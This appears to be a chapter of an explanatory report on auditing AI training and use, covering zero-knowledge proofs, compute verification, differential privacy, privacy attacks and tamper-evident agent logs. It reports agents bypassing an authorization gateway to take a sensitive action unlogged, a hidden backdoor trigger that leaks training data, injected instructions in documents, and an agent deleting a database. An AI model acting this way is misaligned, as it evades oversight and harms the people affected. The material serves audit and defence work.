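The least demanding approach is to prove something about the trained model, not about how it was trained. In zkLLMPoT, the October 2026 system by Liang and colleagues, the auditor first decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable. The developer then commits to the model's weights. The auditor chooses the test questions only after this commitment, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the test and proves the score.

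The auditor could test the model by comparing its errors on two groups of patients, measuring how well it predicts harmful text, or submitting letter 4417 to see whether the model predicts its wording suspiciously well.

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving takes 131 seconds. Checking a proof takes less than half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 megabytes long. Committing to the smaller models' weights takes another two to three and a half minutes, but the developer has to do it only once. At 50 seconds per proof, a test with 1,000 patient cases of 512 tokens each would take about 14 hours.

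Liang and colleagues obtained these times by measuring the main operations of a proof separately, on artificial numbers of the right size, and adding up the results. They estimated some of the times for other model sizes from measured curves. They did not time a complete proof from a real model's weights to a final score. Their design describes how to connect the parts and hide the data, but the figures should count as estimates until someone runs the whole procedure.

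The "PoT" in the system's name stands for "proof of training", but a valid proof would show only that the committed model got a certain score. It would not show which data the developer used, or even that the developer trained the model. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading the result as a guarantee about where a model came from. The proof is also for a copy of the model with rounded weights, whose score could differ slightly from that of the version patients use.

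Allen and colleagues mention Confidential-PROFITT, which goes further for a much simpler type of model, a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The system proves that a developer trained the tree under a fairness rule, while keeping both the tree and the data secret.

| System | What a valid proof establishes | Model in the test | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
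| Garg and colleagues | The model came from the stated training on committed data | 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, plus an hour to commit |
| Kaizen | Each training step followed the stated procedure | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per step |
| ZkAudit | The training followed the procedure, and the answer to an auditor's question is correct | 3.5 million weights | Up to 328 seconds per image in each step |
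| VeriLoRA | A training step for a small add-on was correct | Up to 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds per step |
| ZKPROV | The developer has a dataset description that the hospital signed | 8 billion weights | About 1.5 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The committed model got the stated score | Up to 13 billion weights, in separate parts | Up to 131 seconds per 512 tokens |

The fastest systems for large models prove the least about training. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks that need lasting evidence and can't rely on trust in hardware. They prefer proofs of a random sample for a constant stream of events, and trusted execution environments where people already trust the hardware.

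### A proposal for the largest training runs

Governments have a particular reason to want proofs about the largest models. The AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but regulators have to rely on developers to report that number. An international agreement to limit training would have the same problem, with much more at stake.

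Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to check such claims in June 2026. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, and they assume a training budget of $100 million. The procedure has four stages:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the dataset, the initial weights and an exact description of the training procedure. The auditor picks random items from the dataset, and the developer proves that it carried out one training step on them correctly.
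2. During training, the developer hashes six intermediate results in every layer at every step and adds the hashes to a chain. Monitoring devices hash the data that passes between machines.
3. The auditor, who committed to a secret random number before training began, signs the last link of the chain and then reveals the number. It determines which steps, layers and individual values the auditor will check.
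4. The developer repeats the chosen steps from stored weights. It proves that the chosen values follow from the committed data and procedure, and that they match the traffic between the machines.

The auditor never sees the data, the weights or the description of the procedure. As in *SciCheck*, the developer has to commit to its record before it knows which parts the auditor will check.

#### Network monitoring as a witness

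Without the monitoring devices, all the evidence would come from the developer, which could invent a consistent record of a training run that never took place. Training a large model takes many machines, which have to exchange results at every step, so a device on the cables between them provides an independent record. If the developer declares 100,000 steps but the device counts exchanges for 120,000, the auditor can tell without a proof that something is wrong.

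The auditor could install its own device that only reads network traffic. A cheaper option is to use network cards already in the machines that can prove which software they run, but this again requires trust in a manufacturer. Neither option can read the data that GPUs exchange within a single machine. The devices would also have to identify the model's numbers in the traffic, but the software that sends them has no stable, documented format.

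#### Making training repeatable

The developer can prove a repeated step only if the repetition gives exactly the same numbers as the original. The developer repeats its own work on the same type of GPU, so it only has to fix the order in which the GPUs add numbers and doesn't need the rounding records of Srivastava and colleagues.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested this on a model with seven billion weights and eight GPUs. Training took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. They assume the same range of slowdowns for a model 58 times larger, which may be optimistic because the slowdown grows with the length of the text. Developers also often split each layer of a very large model among the GPUs in a machine, which then have to exchange data. The settings that made this exchange repeatable cut its speed by at least 64%. The proposed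 remedy is new software that has not been written yet.

#### What the random checks would catch

Proving every calculation in a single step would be hopeless, so the auditor checks a random sample of values. If 1% of the values in a table are wrong and the auditor checks 4,605 of them, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰.

Even with this shortcut, proving all layers of one step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run this way would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training. The auditor therefore has to sample the steps as well.

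Sampling works well against large-scale cheating. If the developer used twice as much data as it declared, about half of its batches would contain undeclared items, and seven random checks would find one with a probability of

1 − 0.5⁷ ≈ 99%.

Checking a random sample of training steps is unlikely to catch a small deviation. If the auditor checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps and the developer cheated in only one, the chance of catching it is 1%. This is adequate for a government enforcing a limit on computing power, because nobody can exceed such a limit noticeably in one step, but not for a publisher looking for a single book or an investigator looking for a backdoor.

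Honest developers could also fail a check, because GPUs occasionally make undetected errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 of them in a run of this size. A single error looks exactly like a deliberate change, so an auditor would need to set a limit on how many failures to allow, and a dishonest developer could try to stay just below it.

#### The estimated cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million. Most of this comes from making the training repeatable, and hashing accounts for 0.5% to 1.5%. The proofs would add $326,000 if the auditor asked for many small checks and ten complete steps. If the auditor only needed to check a limit on computing power, $15,000 to $25,000 might be enough.

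According to the same paper, however, 500 to 1,000 complete steps would have to be checked in the worst case, when a developer might cheat in any way. That would cost $7 million to $14 million and bring the total to about 9% to 24%. The lower estimate is therefore reasonable for enforcing a limit on computing, but too low for an audit meant to catch subtle changes to the data or procedure.

#### Whether it would work

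The proposal is an unbuilt design and lists thirteen open problems. It describes the proof of the backward calculation as the riskiest. Nobody had demonstrated this proof for a complete language model with the kind of numbers GPUs use, and the first goal is a model with only a million weights. If the proof turned out to be impossible, the whole method would need a redesign. The proposal gives an estimate of about three years for a usable prototype.

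The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only part of their weights for each token. The paper describes ways to extend it, but a regulator could not use the basic version for many current models.

Earlier researchers were much more pessimistic. Yonadav Shavit, who studied how to enforce rules on large training runs, wrote that such proofs could not efficiently handle long sequences of training steps for models with billions of weights. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000 and would reveal the model's design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that both judgements apply to older methods, which prove everything and convert the model's numbers into a form suited to the proof.

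The reply is fair, but the new design reduces computational overhead mainly by proving less. The older estimate is for proving the whole run with certainty, while the proposal offers a high chance of catching large deviations, which is probably the more useful goal for limits on computing power. The title's claim that verification "is possible" is premature because the central proof exists only on paper.

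### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of every training step doesn't show how the starting weights were made. Norvale could secretly train the general model on 2,000 stolen letters, declare the result as its starting point, and produce valid proofs for every step after that. ZkAudit prevents this by requiring the developer to start from random weights or a public model. Norvale would have to start from weights whose hash the general model's developer had signed, and that developer would have to answer any questions about what went into them.

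False entries cause a similar problem. A proof can show that every item in a dataset has a licence that permits training, but not that the licence is genuine. Eastmoor's signatures solve this for the hospital's letters, but nobody signs the pages a developer scrapes from the web. A developer could also have another model rewrite stolen letters and record the results as synthetic data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against poisoned data, which someone has manipulated to make the model misbehave.

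A proof also applies only to the model specified in it. Norvale could prove everything about Norvale-Med 2.1 and still let patients use a different model. To rule this out, Norvale would have to prove that each answer came from the committed weights, and each proof still takes minutes for large models.

Comparing features instead of exact text requires a rule for how similar two texts can be before they are flagged. Discharge letters from the same hospital often follow a template, so a strict rule would flag thousands of letters that share only the template, while a loose one would miss a careful paraphrase. Auditors normally set such a rule by looking at borderline cases. Here they cannot see the letters, so they would have to use their own examples and hope that Norvale's data is similar.

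An auditor can also ask for proof of the wrong property. Suppose Norvale proves that none of its letters contains a patient's first name and surname. The proof is valid, but letter 4417 still contains the birth date and diagnosis that could identify its patient. Reading a few letters under supervision first would help the auditor decide what Norvale should prove about the rest.

Finally, zero knowledge protects everything except the answer. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that an auditor's program could simply output the training data, in which case the developer may refuse to run it. Harmless-looking questions can have the same effect if there are enough of them. An auditor could ask whether the patient in letter 4417 was born before 1960, and then whether the birth date falls in the earlier or later half of the remaining period. Each answer halves the possibilities. Since

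2¹⁶ = 65,536

is more than the 36,500 days in a century, 16 questions are enough to find the exact date, and every one of the 16 proofs would be perfectly zero-knowledge.

Refusing questions about individual letters would not be enough, because broader counts can reveal the same facts, as with the letters that mention HIV. To put a mathematical limit on what all the answers reveal together, Norvale would have to add random noise to them.

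## Differential privacy in training and in published audit results

Suppose the auditor again asks how many letters mention HIV, but Norvale adds a random number to every answer. If the count is lower without letter 4417, the auditor cannot tell whether the letter or the noise caused the difference. Differential privacy measures how much protection such noise gives. It applies to any result calculated from personal data, including the weights of a model.

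### What epsilon means for someone trying to guess

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one record. For example, D contains letter 4417 and D′ does not. A procedure M that involves some randomness, such as a training run, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ eᵋ × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The letter can therefore make any result at most eᵋ times as likely, where e is about 2.718. The small number δ (delta) allows for rare results that break this limit. Developers often set δ to one divided by the number of records, which would be 1 in 100,000 for Norvale.

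Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Norvale did or did not train on letter 4417, and then examines the model. If δ is zero, the odds that it did can rise from 1:1 to at most eᵋ:1, so that person's confidence cannot exceed eᵋ / (1 + eᵋ).

| Epsilon | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

The limit holds even if the guesser knows every other letter and has unlimited computing power. An epsilon of 8 guarantees the patient very little protection, although it does not mean that anyone could reach 99.97% in practice. The limit also depends on the guesser's starting odds. A guesser who starts with a 1% suspicion can reach at most 2.7% confidence at an epsilon of 1, but up to 96.8% at an epsilon of 8.

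The guarantee covers one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. If Norvale treats each letter as a record and trains with an epsilon of 2, a patient with five letters has an epsilon of 5 × 2 = 10, which is a very weak guarantee.

### How private training works

The usual method changes the ordinary training step in two places:

1. Norvale draws a random batch of letters and calculates a separate gradient for each one.
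2. It clips the gradients. If one is longer than a fixed limit C, Norvale shrinks it to length C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the number of letters.
4. It uses the result to adjust the weights.

For a model with two weights, a letter might have the gradient (6, 8), whose length is √(6² + 8²) = 10. If the limit on length is 5, the gradient is halved to (3, 4). No letter, however unusual, can then change the sum of the gradients by more than 5, and the noise is large enough to obscure a change of that size.

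Each step still reveals a little, so the developer must track the total. Suppose Norvale used all its letters in every step, with noise 50 times the clipping limit and a δ of 1 in 100,000. One step would have an epsilon of about 0.096. Adding up the epsilons of 100 steps would give 9.6, but a more careful method called Rényi accounting gives about 1. It adds up a different measure of privacy loss and converts the total to epsilon only at the end, which reflects how unlikely it is that every step reveals as much as it could. Small random batches reduce the total further, because each letter is left out of most steps.

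### The cost in accuracy

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with one billion weights that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Its epsilon is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The table compares it with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the somewhat larger GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
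|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a description continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General-knowledge questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google concludes that private training currently produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of this gap may exist because VaultGemma used an older training recipe than Gemma 3.

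In return, the model seems to have memorised nothing. Google took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It found no exact or approximate copies, whereas every ordinary Gemma model produced some. However, the formal guarantee is weaker for repeated documents, because the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times and Google counted each copy separately. For a document included seven times, the limit rises to 7 × 2 = 14.

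A small developer would find private training harder. VaultGemma averaged about 518,000 sequences per step, which made the noise tiny compared with what the model learned. The same noise spread over a batch of 100 letters would be about 5,000 times as strong. Norvale could use larger batches, but it has only 100,000 letters in total.

Privately trained models also state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, further trained a model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI that it could not have seen before. They had it write articles on the same AI topics and used a program to check each claim. After ordinary training, 37.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 33.8% after private training at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8. The model scored 32.9% before this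 further training, so private training at an epsilon of 8 produced no measurable improvement on these topics.

Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads the model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A fact had to appear several times in the data before a privately trained model learned it, but private training did not erase what the model had learned earlier. If Norvale trained privately on the hospital's letters, its chatbot would probably keep its general medical knowledge but learn little about rare illnesses, and might generate false details about them. Norvale would need to test factual accuracy directly, because a common measure of how well a model predicts text did not reveal the problem.

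### Testing for leaks with planted records

The noise in private training has to stay secret, because anyone who knew it could subtract it. This secrecy gives developers an opportunity to leave the noise out, and they have an incentive to do so because the model would be more accurate. Honest developers can also make mistakes. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) points out that private training is complicated to program and that errors are hard to notice.

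The simplest check is to plant artificial records, called canaries, and see whether the model gives them away. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a version that needs only one training run. The auditor writes 1,000 fake letters, has Norvale train on a random selection of them, and then guesses which ones it used. If 730 guesses are correct, the formula for the guesser's confidence gives an epsilon of at least

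ln(730 / 270) ≈ 1.0,

or about 0.9 after allowing for luck. If Norvale had claimed an epsilon of 0.5, the test would have disproved the claim.

A good audit result proves much less than a bad one, because a stronger test might have found more leakage. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite an audit that measured 1.6 for a model whose guaranteed limit was 8. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports even larger gaps for models that recognise images. For pictures of clothing, random canaries gave estimates of 0.124 when the limit was 8 and 0.120 when it was 1, so the test could hardly distinguish the weaker guarantee from the stronger one. Specially designed canaries raised the estimate at a limit of 8 to 0.392, and a different way of scoring the guesses raised it several times further.

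Researchers are still improving these tests. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) uses the statistical distribution of the canaries' scores to learn more from a single training run. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) has a language model write the canaries. This would suit a hospital because auditors can read invented letters without seeing anything about real patients. Auditors can use strange canaries to test the worst case and realistic ones to check whether letters like a typical patient's are at risk.

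Even improved tests from outside cannot guarantee that a model was trained privately. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* that a developer can build a secret trigger into a model that otherwise behaves exactly like a privately trained one. The trigger is a digital signature, so anyone with the signing key can make the model output its training data, but an auditor without the key cannot find the trigger by querying the model. The auditor therefore needs evidence about the training itself.

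### Proving that the developer added the noise

Shamsabadi and colleagues designed the first zero-knowledge proof of private training. The developer commits to the dataset, agrees the settings with the auditor, and proves for every step that it

- chose the batch at random;
- calculated a separate gradient for each record;
- clipped each gradient to the agreed limit;
- added noise of the agreed strength;
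- updated the weights correctly.

It also proves the total number of steps. The auditor can then calculate epsilon from the agreed settings by a public formula.

The random numbers are difficult to generate because neither party can safely choose them alone. Norvale could pick noise close to zero, and the auditor could subtract the noise and learn about the patients. So Norvale first commits to a secret random number k, and the auditor replies with a random number r. Norvale then combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Norvale can't steer the result because it committed to k before seeing r, and the auditor can't calculate the result without k. All the randomness in the training is derived from this combined number, and Norvale proves that it used that number.

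The method is slow. In one test, a model that recognised everyday objects in pictures reached 91% accuracy with an epsilon of 0.55, but its 225 training steps took about 100 hours. A model with 80% accuracy and an epsilon of 0.18 took four hours. Both models used logistic regression on features that another model had extracted from the pictures.

Bell and colleagues cut the time for a similar task from about 100 hours to three on a laptop. They changed the training method so that an auditor only has to check that the model is close to the best solution, which takes less work than finding it. Their method works for simple models with a single best solution, but not for the neural networks behind chatbots.

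#### VeriDP

*VERIDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) extends the proofs to neural networks. Its system proves much the same operations as the earlier one and also uses a Merkle tree to show that every record in a batch belongs to the committed dataset. It combines the proofs of all steps into a single proof of about 4 kilobytes, which anyone can check in a few milliseconds. In the earlier system, only the auditor who took part could check the proof.

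For an image-recognition network with 11.2 million weights, proving 20 steps took 86 minutes on one processor core, or 4.3 minutes a step. Proving time grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. At that rate, proving one step for a model with a billion weights would take more than six hours, and proving Norvale's 3,000 steps would take more than two years. More processors would help, but for a chatbot the sealed-hardware checks in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* look more practical.

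VeriDP's randomness is less trustworthy than the earlier system's because no auditor contributes to it. The developer commits to k, and a hash of the commitment, the dataset's root and the step number replaces the auditor's r. Norvale could privately try thousands of values of k, see the noise each would produce, and publish only the commitment it preferred. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that their design prevents this, but they also recommend adding public random numbers from an outside source. That precaution seems essential, and the numbers must be released after Norvale publishes its commitment.

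Other details also need attention before anyone relies on the system:

- **Accounting.** The paper describes the calculation of epsilon as part of the proof in one place, but lists it among the things the system does not certify in another. An auditor should recalculate it.
- **Secrecy.** The paper promises to hide the model's weights, but the protocol lists the weights before each step among its public inputs.
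- **Accuracy.** The protocol adds the full noise after averaging the gradients instead of before. With batches of 100 letters, this would make the noise 100 times as strong as necessary. The experiments measured time, proof size and memory, but not how well the models worked.

A proof of private training also does not cover how the developer prepared the data. Norvale could copy one patient's letter into 100 records before committing to the dataset. It would clip each copy correctly, but together the copies could have 100 times the permitted influence. Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest extending the proof to rule out such manipulation.

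### How private training blocks outside checks

An author who suspects that a developer trained a model on a text without permission can try membership inference, which tests from the model's behaviour whether the text was in its training data. A patient could check for a letter in the same way. But this is exactly what the guesser in the definition of differential privacy does, so stronger protection makes the test less informative.

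The definition of differential privacy limits how much of the training data a test can detect. Suppose a test wrongly flags as training data 1% of the texts the developer never used. Ignoring δ, it can detect at most 2.7% of the texts the developer did use if epsilon is 1, and 7.4% if epsilon is 2.

Such tests are already weak for large models without private training. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to see how well one of the strongest tests could do. The test compares the target model's predictions for a text with those of 128 similar models, some trained on the text and some not. They measured how often the test gave a higher score to a text from the training data than to one from outside it. Guessing would achieve 50%.

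For models trained once on each text, the best result was 69.9%, and for the largest model, with a billion weights, it was 55.3%. The test worked better when texts were repeated. It scored 62.0% on a small model trained once on its data and 74.4% on one trained twice on half as much data. An outsider could hardly afford to train 128 copies of a commercial chatbot, and cheaper tests often do no better than guessing. Hayes and colleagues say some earlier results of about 80% were misleading because the texts outside the training data were newer, so the tests could just recognise recent writing.

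Further training on a small, specialised dataset leaves clearer traces, which matters for Norvale. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores of up to about 72%. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports 74.1% on clinical notes with an eight-billion-weight model and 77.4% with a 70-billion-weight model. With the smaller model, the test identified 12.4% of the notes that were in the training data and wrongly flagged 1% of those that were not.

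Even that would be poor evidence in a dispute. If a developer had used 100 of 1,000 texts, the test would correctly flag about 12 of those 100 and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900, so more than two in five accusations would be false.

Training on a large collection is easier to detect than training on a single text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers now combine weak signals from many records to test whether a model learned from a whole dataset. Differential privacy protects much less against such tests, because its limit grows with the number of records. A novel of 100,000 words fills about 130 of VaultGemma's sequences, so the limit for the whole book would be 130 × 2 = 260, which is too high to rule anything out. A publisher with thousands of books might therefore still detect their use, while an illustrator with one drawing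 or a patient with one letter could not.

Training with differential privacy seems worthwhile for medical records, because it protects patients and the membership test that outsiders lose was unreliable anyway. But that test does not need the developer's cooperation. If private training makes it useless, a person who wants to check whether a single text was used depends on the developer to keep a committed list of its training data and to answer questions about it.

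### Adding noise to published counts

The same mathematics can protect the results of an audit. Suppose Norvale publishes how many patients its chatbot sent to the wrong clinic each month. Each patient can change the count by at most one, so for an epsilon of 0.1 it adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve, with a scale of 1 / 0.1 = 10. The typical size of the noise, its standard deviation, is

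√2 × 10 ≈ 14.

About 95% of the time, the published number is within 30 of the true one. If the number of errors rises from 1,200 in January to 1,500 in February, the noise is too small to hide the increase, and readers can see that something has gone wrong.

If the question is whether the chatbot's advice killed a patient, the true count is 0 or 1, but the published count might be 9 or −6. A reader who began with even odds could be at most 52.5% sure of the answer. Better statistics cannot fix this, because differential privacy hides facts about individuals, such as whether one patient died.

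An auditor could reduce the noise by asking the same question many times. The average of 100 answers has noise of only about 1.4, but by simple addition the 100 answers have a total epsilon of

100 × 0.1 = 10,

which would allow a guesser to be 99.995% certain about a patient. A more careful calculation brings the total down to about 5.3 with a δ of 1 in 100,000, but that is still weak protection. Norvale therefore has to set a total budget and refuse further questions once the auditor has used it up. An auditor should spend that budget on the most important counts, because a question about appointment times uses as much of it as one about missed emergencies.

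Noise can also hide a developer's false reporting. If Norvale counted 55 serious errors and published 40, a reader who knew the typical noise was 14 would have no reason to be suspicious. To prevent this, Norvale and the auditor could generate the random numbers together, as in *Confidential-DPproof*, and Norvale could then prove that it added the resulting noise to the true count.

### Clio and Urania

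AI companies increasingly publish reports on what people use their chatbots for. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, produces such reports with a system called Clio, recently renamed Anthropic Insights. One language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. The system then groups similar conversations and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. Another model describes each remaining group, and a third checks the descriptions for personal information.

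These precautions do not provide a mathematical guarantee. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details might survive several stages, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anyone in it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations. An attacker who could add their own conversations and knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted conversations, almost always correctly. The success rate fell as the total number of conversations grew.

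In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with the system, and reported that external testers had not identified any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the testers did not consider that researchers or their acquaintances could plant conversations. Anthropic had questioned how practical the attack was but accepted that there was a risk. Kairouz also helped develop a competing system at Google, but the experiment gives good reason not to treat Clio's summaries as anonymous merely because they passed several filters.

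The Google system, Urania, uses differential privacy throughout. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe the process:

1. A program turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its topic, and finds the centres of the main groups with a noisy calculation.
2. It adds noise to the size of each group and drops any group that falls below a threshold.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation in a sample from the group, using a fixed list. The program adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
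4. Another language model writes a summary of the group from these keywords alone.

The first three stages each have their own epsilon, and the total is their sum. The last stage adds nothing to the total, because the model is not given any conversations and so cannot reveal more than the keywords do. The developer must take the fixed list from public data or use more of the privacy budget to create it privately.

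*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) reports that Google has used Urania to study how people generate and edit images. It adds that evaluators in earlier tests preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without privacy protection, perhaps because general keywords describe a group well. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods with strict privacy guarantees, including Urania, and leaves out most others because they lack such guarantees at some stage.

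Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately, so a patient who talks to the chatbot every day has much weaker protection than one who uses it once. The guarantee also covers only the published summaries, and the company still holds the conversations. The noise can create a topic that nobody discussed, because an empty group that passes the threshold by chance gets random keywords. An auditor should therefore not treat a small group in such a report as evidence that something happened.

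Clio and Urania can both show that patients ask more about heart medicines than they did last year. But if the chatbot told three patients to stop taking theirs, Clio would discard such a small group, and Urania probably would too. An investigator would need the original log to find out what the chatbot told those patients.

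## Logs of what AI agents do

To find out what the chatbot told those three patients, an investigator has to open the log of its actions. That log usually contains far more about people than the conversations do, because an agent reads much that it never shows the user. Suppose a patient asks the chatbot to move a scan to a day when her daughter can drive her, and it answers that Thursday at 11:00 is free. To find that slot, it may have opened the patient's file, the daughter's contact details and a clinic calendar with the names of 30 other patients. It also needed a password or access key to open the calendar. The daughter and the 30 patients never used the chatbot and cannot know that its log now contains their details.

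The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) warn that usage logs and similar data can reveal a person's habits, intentions and private circumstances. Unlike most training data, they often lead directly to an identifiable user. According to Rijo's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026), a newer version from August adds that a system may process personal data in its intermediate steps even if neither the question nor the final answer contains any.

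Logging less would make many accidents impossible to explain. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that agents mostly fail through a wrong sequence of actions, so an investigator has to reconstruct the whole sequence. When a coding agent deletes a company's database, people want to know which command ran, which safety rule checked it and whether anyone approved it. If an attacker hid an instruction in a document, the agent may take several steps before acting on it, so the investigator also needs a record of what the agent had read. That record makes the log so sensitive.

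### What the Agent Flight Recorder stores

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their Agent Flight Recorder to keep this material available without exposing it to everyone who checks the log. Each event has eight fields. The table shows what they might contain for the cardiology booking at Norvale.

| Field | Norvale's invented entry |
|---|---|
| Intent | Book cardiology for patient 88213 on 11 September |
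| Policy evaluation | Booking rule, version 7: allowed |
| Human approval | Patient confirmed at 10:01; wording of the question |
| Execution | Exact command sent to the booking system |
| Effects | Booking system's reply: appointment created |
| Context provenance | Sources and hashes of the blood test and calendar; live system, not the test system |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's program and booking tool |
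| Delegation provenance | Request from Eastmoor's reception agent, which may only ask for bookings |

The context field needs only a document's hash, so the recorder doesn't have to copy the document every time the agent uses it. But the effects field contains whatever a tool returned, so when the agent opened the calendar, the 30 names went into that field.

The recorder encrypts the eight fields and stores them outside the log. The log itself gets a short record with the event's number, a hash of its contents and the hash of the previous record. It also shows the time, the tool's name and the recorder's identity in plain text. After every 100 events, the recorder builds a Merkle tree from the records and combines its root with the last published value:

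published valueₜ = H(batch rootₜ ‖ published valueₜ₋₁)

It puts this value on a public blockchain. No contents go there, not even in encrypted form.

Every event has its own encryption key. The recorder calculates the keys in two steps with a one-way function:

- master secret + batch number → batch key
- batch key + event number → event key

Anyone with a batch key can calculate the key of every event in that batch, but nobody can calculate the batch key from an event key. Bindschaedler and colleagues call a batch an epoch and its key an epoch key.

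### Showing an auditor three events out of a thousand

Suppose Eastmoor complains that the chatbot booked a patient into the wrong clinic, and the log for that morning has 1,000 events. An auditor wants to see three of them, all in the fifth batch: event 412, when the agent read the blood test; event 415, when it asked the patient to confirm; and event 416, when it made the booking.

1. Norvale calculates the three event keys. It sends them to the auditor with the encrypted contents, the three records and a membership proof for each. For a batch of 100, a proof has seven hashes, or 7 × 32 = 224 bytes.
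2. The auditor decrypts the contents, hashes them and compares each result with the hash in the record.
3. The auditor works up the tree from each record to the batch root, combines it with the previous published value and compares the result with the one on the blockchain.
4. The auditor checks that each published value refers to the one before it, which shows that no whole batch is missing.

The auditor now knows that Norvale has not changed these three events since it published the batch, and cannot decrypt the other 997.

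Choosing the right three events is harder than checking them. If the auditor chooses them from the list of records, they see the time and tool name of all 1,000 events. A tool name like "order HIV test" would reveal a lot, so Norvale should give its tools broad names. If Norvale chooses the events instead, it might leave out an embarrassing one, although the numbering would still show the auditor that events 413 and 414 exist.

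Separate fields in a log can reduce how much an investigator has to read. In a test with planted failures, a word search for safety-rule checks in an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. Searching the right field returned only the relevant match. But if the log is encrypted, only Norvale can search its contents, so the auditor has to trust Norvale to report every match.

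### What the recorder costs

In tests on artificial workloads, recording an event typically took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Ordinary logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, so the recorder added about 27 microseconds, not the 48 that Bindschaedler and colleagues describe as added time. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to finish a batch and sign its root.

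A further test replayed five real runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in total. The recorder added about 14 microseconds per event, which is negligible next to a command that takes a second. These runs included no human approvals and no requests from other agents, so they did not test the fields that would matter most in a dispute between two organisations.

Publishing the roots costs an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and assumed prices for it, so the real cost will vary. With batches of 100 events and an agent that produces one event a second, someone who takes over the agent's computer can rewrite up to 100 seconds of unpublished events. Batches of ten reduce this to ten seconds but raise the cost from $2.30 to $22.95.

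The recorder detected every change, deletion and reordering tested. A hash chain alone missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. Only the published roots exposed a second, conflicting version of the log.

### Actions that never reach the log

The Flight Recorder is not guaranteed to record everything. If the agent acts by a route that bypasses the recorder, the log omits the action and still passes every check.

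An agent's actions can go unlogged without anyone intending it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a separate computer that decides whether an agent may use a tool and logs each decision. In trials with two agent programs, the programs' built-in tools remained switched on, and the model used them for the sensitive action without going through the gateway. Kodathala's remedies include making the gateway the network's only exit and storing passwords there. The agent then refers to a password by a placeholder name, and the gateway fills in the real one after approving the call.

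Placeholders also help keep secrets out of the log. *Soei* found that agents tend to repeat secrets they have come across, and an agent that never receives a password can't repeat it. It could still copy one it finds in a document.

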